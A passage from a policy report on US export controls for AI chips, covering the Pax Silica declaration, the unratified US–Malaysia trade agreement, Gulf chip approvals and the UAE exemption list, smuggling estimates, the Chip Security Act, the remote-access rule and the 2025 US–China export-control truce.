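Most of the later signatories add little control over chips, though. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed on the first day. Of the other governments with something close to a veto over chip production, only the Netherlands has joined since, and Taiwan is still missing. Bean reports other complaints that the group is unfocused, is centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

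A supporter could fairly answer that Pax Silica is mainly meant to increase supply, and that a country with minerals or cheap power can help even if it has never made a chip. But factories get minerals through contracts. Bean himself wants to see specific agreements to buy the output of mines, and thinks a few of those by the group's first anniversary would add much to its credibility.

The signature might still have value as a signal. Al Hajeri valued the confirmation that the UAE was a trusted partner, and investors may value it too. China's foreign ministry also responded to the San Francisco Declaration, objecting to "exclusive groupings", according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. But Verdier's argument implies that a signature that requires nothing of a government is poor evidence that it means to cooperate. Singapore and Kazakhstan have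 also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

Some non-binding agreements later become binding, and the San Francisco text could be a first step towards that, with a smaller group going further than the rest. So far, it has gone further only in its definitions. No EU member signed it, so the Netherlands, where ASML is based, is not included. However, the event was billed as a founders' retreat, and EU members may not have had the chance to sign.

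The signal has also done little to make the United States keep its own promises. Tseng reports that on the day of the San Francisco signing, BIS released a rule to keep Chinese-headquartered companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. This appears to be the rule that adds licence requirements for Singapore, a founding member. If so, the United States promised to protect sensitive technology together with Singapore and tightened Singapore's own access to it on the same day. Singapore could have claimed a breach under a treaty with a firm access clause, but under the declaration it can only ask for an exemption.

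## The US and Malaysian trade agreement and its duty to align export controls

On 26 October 2025, the United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that would oblige Malaysia to follow American export controls. The agreement mostly uses "shall", while the Pax Silica Declaration promises efforts. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) called the agreement "legally binding" in *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. By late November 2026, Malaysia had not ratified it, and the Malaysian trade minister had declared it "null and void" and later demanded the tariff rate it promised.

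### Malaysia's place in the chip trade

*Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age* (Badrul Hisham, 2025) describes Malaysia as a global leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips. In 2024, semiconductors made up RM56.2 billion, or about 28%, of Malaysia's RM198.65 billion in exports to the United States. But this industry gives Malaysia little influence over the most capable AI chips, because TSMC controls the advanced packaging they need.

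Malaysia matters more for what happens to those chips after they leave the factory. Its growing data-centre industry can rent compute to Chinese companies, and traders can ship American chips through Malaysia to buyers that American exporters are barred from supplying directly. A permit rule can stop these shipments if customs officers find them, but it doesn't affect rentals.

### The permit rule of July 2025

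Malaysia moved to control shipments of AI chips before it had any agreement with the United States. On 14 July 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). A week earlier, there had been reports that the United States might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025). The ministry probably hoped to make such a restriction unnecessary.

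The legal text is narrower than the announcement. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) relies on a "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010. That section covers goods that are not on the national control list if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse them. The exporter must then notify the ministry at least 30 days before shipping, and officials decide whether the shipment needs a permit.

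The performance thresholds largely copy the American ones. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, a permit application must also include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. BIS therefore has to approve a shipment of American chips before Malaysia will.

But the rule only covers misuse involving weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a trader in Penang wants to send servers full of H100s to a Chinese online retailer for recommending products. American law requires a licence for that shipment. On a plain reading of the directive, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains, the trader doesn't even have to notify the Malaysian authorities. The ministry could interpret the rule more broadly, but both law firms were unsure whether it would.

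Where the directive does apply, a person who knowingly breaks it faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to RM10 million, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The directive covers chips from any country, a wider range than the ministry announced.

### What the agreement would require

The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) would close the gap in the Penang example. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia, "through its domestic regulatory process", to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to stop its companies from weakening those controls, including by backfilling. American controls on AI chips don't depend on a link to weapons of mass destruction, so Malaysia would have to control the retailer's servers too.

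Article 5.2 relies on American law instead of listing goods itself, so it is as precise as that law. The text doesn't specify whether "in force" means in force at any given time or on the day of signature. Under the first reading, BIS can change Malaysia's duties by amending its own regulations, without asking Malaysia. Under the second, Malaysia has to follow only the rules of October 2025, and the clause will become less useful as chips and controls change.

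Most of the duties concerning security fall on Malaysia.

| Subject | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Must align with American controls and prevent backfilling | "May" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own controls |
| Companies on American blacklists | Must cooperate with a view to restricting dealings with them, within Malaysian law | No matching duty |
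| American import restrictions on other countries | Must adopt an equivalent measure or agree a timetable, once notified | "Intends" to notify Malaysia |
| New trade deals with other countries | Must consult before some digital trade deals | May end the agreement over a deal that threatens "essential U.S. interests" |

The clause saying what the United States "may" do has already proved to be of little value. A new BIS rule adds licence requirements for AI chips for Malaysia and other countries, although Malaysia had signed the agreement and kept its own permit rule in place. Article 5.2 would not have prevented this even if the agreement had been in force.

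### How either side could respond to a breach

The agreement doesn't set up a tribunal or an inspection body, and it doesn't require Malaysia to report the licences it grants. American officials would have to discover backfilling through their own investigations. Under Article 7.4, a party that believes the other has broken a provision may "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law". It should seek consultations first, but only "when practicable".

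This remedy is available to both parties on the same terms, but it favours the larger one. In 2024 Malaysia sold RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States and bought about RM126 billion. American tariffs could close Malaysian factories, while Malaysian tariffs would do little harm to the American economy. The United States can also withhold chips, and Malaysia has nothing comparable to withhold.

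Article 7.4 also lets either party impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security. Malaysia would therefore have taken on a duty to copy American export controls without a firm guarantee of the tariff rate it negotiated in return.

Either party can leave the agreement on 180 days' notice. The United States can also terminate it if Malaysia signs a trade deal that Washington considers harmful and consultations fail. The text doesn't make clear whether the 180-day notice period applies in that case.

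### The dispute over sovereignty

Malaysian critics objected that the agreement gave Washington influence over Malaysian law and threatened the country's neutrality between the United States and China. The trade ministry, MITI, replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods and that any implementation is subject to Malaysian law. It also pointed out that Malaysia already had the Strategic Trade Act. In a later statement, which Badrul Hisham cites in support of the agreement, the ministry said it had held at least ten sessions with policymakers, parliamentary committees and party groups before signing.

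The ministry's reply correctly says that Article 5.2 calls for cooperation, but it omits the second part of the sentence, which obliges Malaysia to align with all American controls. The reference to a "domestic regulatory process" determines how Malaysia adopts those controls and seems to leave it little choice about whether to adopt them. The negotiators could have written a stronger safeguard, as they did in the paragraph on blacklisted companies, which limits Malaysia's cooperation to what is "consistent with applicable requirements of domestic laws".

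The ministry has a better argument about enforcement. No court could order Malaysia to change its regulations, so in practice the government could still refuse and accept the consequences. Whether that counts as sovereignty depends on how severe the consequences are.

The ministry thought the consequences of not signing would be worse. Without the agreement, it expected American tariffs of at least 24% on Malaysian goods instead of 19%, and it feared high tariffs on semiconductors. Malaysia got only a weak assurance on semiconductors. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), the United States "may positively consider" the agreement when it imposes tariffs on national security grounds.

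### How a court ruling removed the benefit

President Trump had imposed the reciprocal tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The US Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Four days later, the administration introduced a 10% import duty for 150 days under a different law.

Importers now paid a 10% tariff on Malaysian goods that would have been taxed at 19% under the agreement. The rate was also 10% for India, which had no finished agreement. The United States had not broken its promise to Malaysia. But Malaysia had offered concessions to reduce a tariff that turned out to be illegal under American law, and it had much less reason to make them once the tariff was gone.

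On 15 March the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the agreement was "null and void" rather than just on hold, according to The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). But later reports said the government was waiting for a formal notice from Washington. In June Johari told parliament that the agreement was unratified, though trade with the United States had grown by 10.1% in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July he promised to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

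"Unratified" is the more accurate description. The agreement enters into force 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia had not completed its own. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's terms. Even that duty ends once the state makes clear that it won't join. Johari's statement in March arguably made that clear, although his government's later conduct suggests that it wanted to keep the option of joining.

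### Both governments now cite the unratified agreement

The US has since rebuilt its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. It opened an investigation into Malaysia in March 2026 and imposed a 10% tariff over forced labour on 24 July. On 25 November, USTR proposed a further measure against what it regards as excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. Malaysia's proposed rate is up to 18% but could reach 25% if USTR finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*.

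The next day Johari invoked the agreement he had called void. According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*, he said "You promised us a 19 percent tariff rate" and insisted that all the new tariffs together must stay below that level. USTR plans to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027, so he has until then to persuade it. For now, only the 10% tariff over forced labour applies.

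It isn't clear whether the proposal would break the 19% ceiling. USTR describes the 18% as "net of" existing Section 301 tariffs. If the 10% tariff counts towards the 18%, the total is 18% and Johari gets what he asked for, but if the 18% is added to it, the total is 28%. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) says the notices contain no formula and don't specify which reading applies. Semiconductor articles already subject to national security tariffs are exempt, so the proposal would affect Malaysia's other exports more than its chips.

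The agreement therefore has political effects that its legal status doesn't explain. Washington considers commitments that Malaysia never ratified when it decides what tariff to charge, and Malaysia argues for a lower tariff by citing a tariff promise that never took effect. Both governments cite the parts of the text that help them, much as they would with a non-binding arrangement.

The economist Geoffrey Williams thinks Malaysia has harmed itself by retreating from the agreement, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. He argues that it had secured favourable terms and now faces possible duties of 25% and renewed scrutiny of its electronics industry. The risk is real, but the proposed rates don't yet show that the US is penalising Malaysia for Johari's words, because USTR proposed the same 18% and 25% for Cambodia and Indonesia.

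### The agreements with Cambodia, Taiwan and Indonesia

The United States signed agreements under the same title with Cambodia, on the same day as Malaysia's, and with Taiwan and Indonesia in February 2026. The last two did not take effect on signature either. According to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*, the Taiwanese agreement takes effect the day after both sides give notice that they have finished their internal procedures, and the Indonesian one 90 days after such notice. Because Washington doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, representative offices conclude agreements on behalf of the two governments.

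An obligation to follow American export controls would have different effects in Cambodia, Indonesia and Taiwan. In Cambodia, it would mainly close a possible transit route, since no important chip firm is based there. Indonesia could become both a transit route and a host for data centres. In Taiwan, the foreign direct product rule already lets BIS restrict many of TSMC's sales, so the obligation would mainly improve enforcement.

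If its agreements broke down, Taiwan could face higher tariffs on ordinary goods and lose preferential treatment for its technology exports. The agreements set a 15% tariff and give preferential treatment to semiconductors and other technology products, which make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026). In return, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American industry. USTR has proposed a rate of up to 15% for Taiwan, or up to 25% if it finds Taiwan's commitments unsatisfactory. Taiwan said it was confident its terms would not change.

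Signing early has not given Malaysia a clear advantage over countries that haven't signed. Singapore has no such agreement and faces a proposed rate of up to 20%, but USTR would consider lowering it to 10% if Singapore concludes one. That is well below the rate Johari is defending, and a government that expects better terms later has little reason to sign quickly.

### Whether ratification would have made it last

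Malaysia's retreat is weak evidence about binding agreements in general because this one never entered into force. It does show that a government can easily abandon binding language before ratification when the benefit offered in exchange disappears.

Ratification might have delayed Malaysia's retreat without preventing it. If the agreement had been in force on 15 March 2026, Malaysia could have given notice that day and left on 11 September. Until then, it would have had to align its export controls with American ones or risk retaliation, and the two governments would have had time to negotiate a new deal. The delay would help if a supplier needed time to change its own controls, but it would not restore Malaysia's reason for staying in the agreement.

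Malaysia's 19% tariff rate needed a firmer legal basis. The president had imposed the underlying tariff without clear authority from Congress, so an American court could remove it regardless of what the two governments had signed. A rate written into law by Congress would have been harder to overturn, although Malaysia would probably have waited much longer for it.

Malaysia's own permit rule has proved more durable. In July 2026 the government notified the World Trade Organization that the licensing requirement for advanced AI chips was in force (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026). No trade agreement obliged Malaysia to keep the rule, but it is easy to keep because it places little burden on most exporters. The ministry had said in 2025 that it was reviewing whether to add the chips to the national control list, but the notification, a year after the rule's adoption, still described them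 as "unlisted".

The Supreme Court's ruling did not remove Malaysia's other reason to keep the rule. Malaysian data centres still need American chips, and BIS's power to block their export comes from the Export Control Reform Act rather than the emergency law behind the tariffs. The bargain might have survived the ruling if Washington had promised a dependable supply of chips in return for alignment, instead of a lower tariff.

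## Chip sales to the Gulf and the security conditions attached

The United States offered Malaysia a lower tariff in return for export controls. It has offered to let the Gulf states buy AI chips in return for assurances about who will own the chips, where they will stay and who may use them. The Biden administration tried to set such terms for the whole world in one regulation, while the Trump administration has mostly negotiated them country by country.

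### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before it left office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy freely. For China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, about 120 countries fell in between, and their imports were capped.

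| Buyer | Limit in H100-equivalents | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer in a middle-tier country | 1,699, outside the country's cap | Notify BIS |
| Middle-tier country as a whole | 49,901 in total through 2027 | No special assurances |
| Middle-tier country whose government gave assurances | About 100,000 | An arrangement with Washington |
| Trusted company from a middle-tier country | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Strict security, and fewer supply ties with China |
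| Trusted American company | No fixed number, but at most 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country | 19 certification and policy requirements |

American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three-quarters in top-tier countries. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one. It would have needed at least four host countries to use its full allowance.

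Trusted companies had to vet staff, report on installed chips and protect model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Four US departments had to approve each company. BIS "strongly encouraged" companies from middle-tier countries to get an assurance from their own government first, which gave that government a reason to negotiate with Washington.

CSIS calculates that the basic country cap would allow a country to buy only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Because the cap limits total compute, a country would get fewer of these faster chips but the same amount of compute. Under a fixed cap, it would still have fallen further behind the top tier each year. The rule was meant to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier.

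### The rescission

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The department told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

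Supporters of the caps could argue that fewer surplus chips abroad would leave fewer to smuggle, and that a small number of audited operators are easier to police than thousands of buyers. Countries in the middle tier also had no good alternative supplier. CSIS cited projections that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's main AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million chips in the United States alone, and that the American companies' chips would be more powerful.

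Harithas accepted that Huawei could not fill the gap soon, but he expected capped countries to gradually move away from American technology. They might pool their resources, develop mid-range chips or build on Chinese open models. He also thought the caps would offend partners such as Poland and the Baltic states, which the rule left out of the top tier even though they had supported American security policy. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody can test either argument against experience.

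The way the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. The Diffusion Rule moved part of that requirement into its new worldwide one, which BIS then stopped enforcing. It took BIS until 31 May 2026 to confirm, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the older requirement still applied. The guidance also let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had. The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the intervening year is unknown, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

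### What the Gulf states were promised and allowed to buy

The United States and the UAE signed a framework on AI cooperation in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. In return, the UAE promised to match its own projects with investment in American data centres, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

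Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with the United States in November 2025. Governments normally give that title to non-binding arrangements. Nothing announced about either Gulf deal suggests that a Gulf government could claim reparation for undelivered chips.

At first, approvals were much smaller than the reported plans. In 2025 the United States authorised Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). For the UAE, that was 7% of one year's supply under the plan Reuters had described. If all 35,000 were GB300s, though, they would equal about 133,000 H100s, well above the basic country cap the administration had just abandoned.

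Qatar received a larger approval on 23 November 2026, for 300,000 chips. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest are for the state-owned company QAI. Most of these chips would therefore have an American owner that BIS can punish in the United States. An approval only permits shipment, so these figures don't show how many chips have arrived.

### The UAE's licence-free list

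In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to certain recipients in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names G42, its cloud company Core42, and the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned corporations do not. Any other buyer needs a licence or a place on the list. The commerce secretary decides on requests for a place within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

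The published conditions are strictest on resale. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved, so G42 can't pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. The rule is looser on location, because G42 may receive chips at any of its addresses in the UAE. It doesn't limit the number of chips or set a schedule for reporting where they are. The Commerce Department had said that the 2025 approvals depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements, but gave few details.

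The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and the introduction to the rule says that they must reapply if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. Export control lawyers interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) had never seen such a clause and could not tell whether G42 would have to register in an American state or sell a majority of its shares. The operative text doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company, and under it the approval ends on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

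BIS linked the new treatment to the UAE's support during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026. It also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. The episode shows how little outsiders can learn about why a recipient is trusted when one government decides alone, though it doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule.

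### Who can inspect, revoke and prosecute

The two governments have a political framework in addition to American export law, which binds the companies. The UAE also has its own export control system. Each gives different officials power over the same chips.

| | Framework between governments | American export law | Emirati export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has obligations | Neither government, legally | Exporters, recipients and anyone who resells the chips | Companies in the UAE |
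| Who can inspect | Nobody without consent | BIS, with the UAE's cooperation on its territory | Emirati officials |
| Who can end access | Either government, by withdrawing | BIS, by revoking a licence or changing the list | Emirati officials, by refusing an export |
| Who can punish | Nobody, beyond ending cooperation | BIS for civil penalties, the Justice Department for crimes | Emirati authorities |

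An individual licence gives BIS more control than listing a company does. BIS can write conditions into a licence for one buyer and one shipment, such as a maximum number of chips or a duty to report their location, and a company that breaks those conditions breaks American law. With a listed company, BIS relies on its general rules and the threat of removing it from the list. That threat is serious for G42, which needs a steady supply of new chips, but it does less to protect chips already delivered.

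BIS export control staff in the UAE work with local authorities but can't enter an Emirati data centre by force, and an American indictment doesn't compel a manager in Abu Dhabi to appear before an American judge. The United States has much more power over Microsoft or Amazon, whose managers, bank accounts and headquarters are within its jurisdiction. This may explain why the administration has favoured data centres owned by American companies, and perhaps also why it raised the idea of making G42 an American company.

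### How many chips reach China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known estimate of smuggling. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate is based on indirect evidence such as press reports.

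Nvidia describes the known diversion of controlled American products as insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" beside China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The company has an interest in that conclusion, and known diversion is a poor guide to total diversion. At the low end of the range, Nvidia would be nearly right. At the median, smugglers would have moved almost three times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. The number of smuggled chips also matters less if Washington sells to China openly. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Chinese companies received approval for 879,868 AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026.

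Prosecutors have found only part of the smuggling trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used false paperwork to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $25,000 a chip, as CSIS's figures imply, that is roughly 6,400 chips, or less than 5% of the median estimate of chips smuggled in a single year. Host countries can prosecute too. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up.

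A larger case may follow against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia. Infobae reports that the United States is criminally investigating the company over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export control laws and will cooperate.

BIS has few people for this work. Its total budget was about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. An inspector can count the chips in one data centre in a day or two, but one officer could not inspect hundreds of sites across several countries. The same small staff would enforce any licence conditions, so stricter conditions might change little without more inspectors.

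### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement. The department could choose among methods such as location signals from the chip, on-site audits and sworn statements.

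Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, so a company that knew when the auditors were coming could move its chips first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the department could order surprise visits, but the bill doesn't require them. A sworn statement would be an even weaker check on a company that already lies on its export papers.

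In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives never put it in writing.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had approved the Act for inclusion in the defence bill, which had not yet passed and also contains the MATCH Act. The third chip measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The White House had added provisions to that bill on Chinese access through foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

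If the president signed the package on 20 December 2026, the department would have until 20 December 2027 to require the mechanisms. The requirement would mostly not apply to chips that reached the Gulf before then, unless someone re-exported or transferred them. Under the Act, the mechanisms would only reveal where a chip is, not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before running.

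### Renting chips in foreign data centres

Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 200 GB300s at CSIS's conversion rate.

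BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer across several sites. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator that later starts renting installed chips to such a customer needs authorisation at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, which moves much of the checking from BIS to companies.

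The rule seems to cover the UAE's approved companies too. The July exemption did not override BIS's general end-use restrictions, which include the new control. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence but would need one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

A wide exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, depends on such systems, and CSIS expected it to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A company renting out chips would find it hard to tell from outside whether they were being used to rank videos or to train a language model.

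BIS's authority to issue the rule is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that computing services were not subject to its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. A data centre operator could cite both facts to challenge the rule, though Congress might settle the question by passing a statute.

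### Speed against dependence on Washington

American export law can apply to a data centre in Abu Dhabi without a treaty, and BIS can change it very quickly. The UAE rule took effect on the day it was filed for public inspection, and the rule on remote access took effect three days after filing. Neither rule needed approval from a foreign parliament or the US Senate.

That speed harms buyers. Before 2025 the United States blocked most large chip sales to the UAE. The UAE then faced a published cap that never applied, followed by individual approvals and an exemption that expires for its main AI company after nine months. Malaysia went from a planned cap to relatively open access, and then to a licence requirement in November 2026. Data centres take years to build and pay off, and are often financed with borrowed money, so a rule change can badly hurt their owners even if it is later reversed.

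G42 sells "sovereign AI", computing that lets other governments keep legal control of their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming an American company would "fatally compromise" that pitch, because American investigators with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. The UAE might have to choose between its chip supply and the business it wanted the chips for.

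The UAE has some leverage of its own. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. G42's shareholders include Microsoft, which has influence in Washington. These ties make a sudden cut-off less likely, but they make it harder for BIS to punish a breach. An official who found chips missing would have to weigh the violation against the investment programme and military cooperation over Iran.

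A binding supply agreement could give the UAE a notice period before any cut-off and an independent ruling on whether it had broken its assurances. In return, Washington could ask for inspection rights that now depend on Emirati goodwill. The US administration has little reason to limit its freedom to cut off supply while Nvidia's chips are so much better than the alternatives. If Chinese suppliers caught up, its bargaining position would weaken, and Gulf governments would have less reason to offer inspections in exchange for American chips.

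## The US and Chinese truce on export controls

The Gulf states have little to withhold if Washington cuts off their chips, but China can stop exporting rare earths, which American industry depends on. These metals go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In late 2025 the United States and China suspended some of their newest export controls against each other without a treaty, although both already had binding obligations on export restrictions.

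### What trade law already requires

Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a binding treaty. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it lists export licences among the forbidden methods. Requiring a licence to export H100s to China therefore breaks the treaty unless an exception covers it.

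Under the exception in Article XXI, a member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or an emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that this wording leaves the decision entirely to the member. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over transit. It ruled for Russia, but held that panels may check whether one of the listed circumstances exists and whether the member is acting in good faith.

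China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, two months after BIS introduced them. The United States agreed to consultations in the case, known as DS615, but replied that the WTO should not review national security measures. When the truce began almost three years later, China had still not asked for a panel.

A panel would probably have achieved little. The loser can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The panel's report then has no legal effect, and the WTO can't authorise retaliation. The United States made such an appeal in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its security tariffs on steel and aluminium. China may also have been wary of winning, because a narrow reading of Article XXI would threaten its own mineral controls, which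 it defends on security grounds.

The same treaty once worked quite well between the two countries. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan filed complaints under it over China's export quotas on rare earths. China lost its appeal in 2014 and abolished the quotas within months. China had defended the quotas as conservation measures, so the security exception wasn't at issue. The Appellate Body could also still decide appeals at the time.

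### The exchange of 2025

In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Its Affiliates Rule covers any foreign firm at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). A company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would need licences too, because the stakes total 55%. One affected business was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the listed Chinese company Wingtech.

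China responded on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths, along with controls on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Part of the package copied the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign-made magnets and certain other goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would review licence applications for advanced chip production case by case. The next day, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

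Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend the new measures for a year. The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The Chinese rule on foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December, never took effect.

The two governments did not publish a joint signed text. The White House issued a fact sheet, China's Ministry of Commerce issued its own statements, and each government carried out its part through its own regulations. According to the White House, China would issue general licences that would in effect remove its earlier mineral controls as well, but the Chinese notices only suspended specific measures. A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that China's general licensing requirements remained in place (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of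 critical minerals*, 2026).

### What replaced the one-year truce

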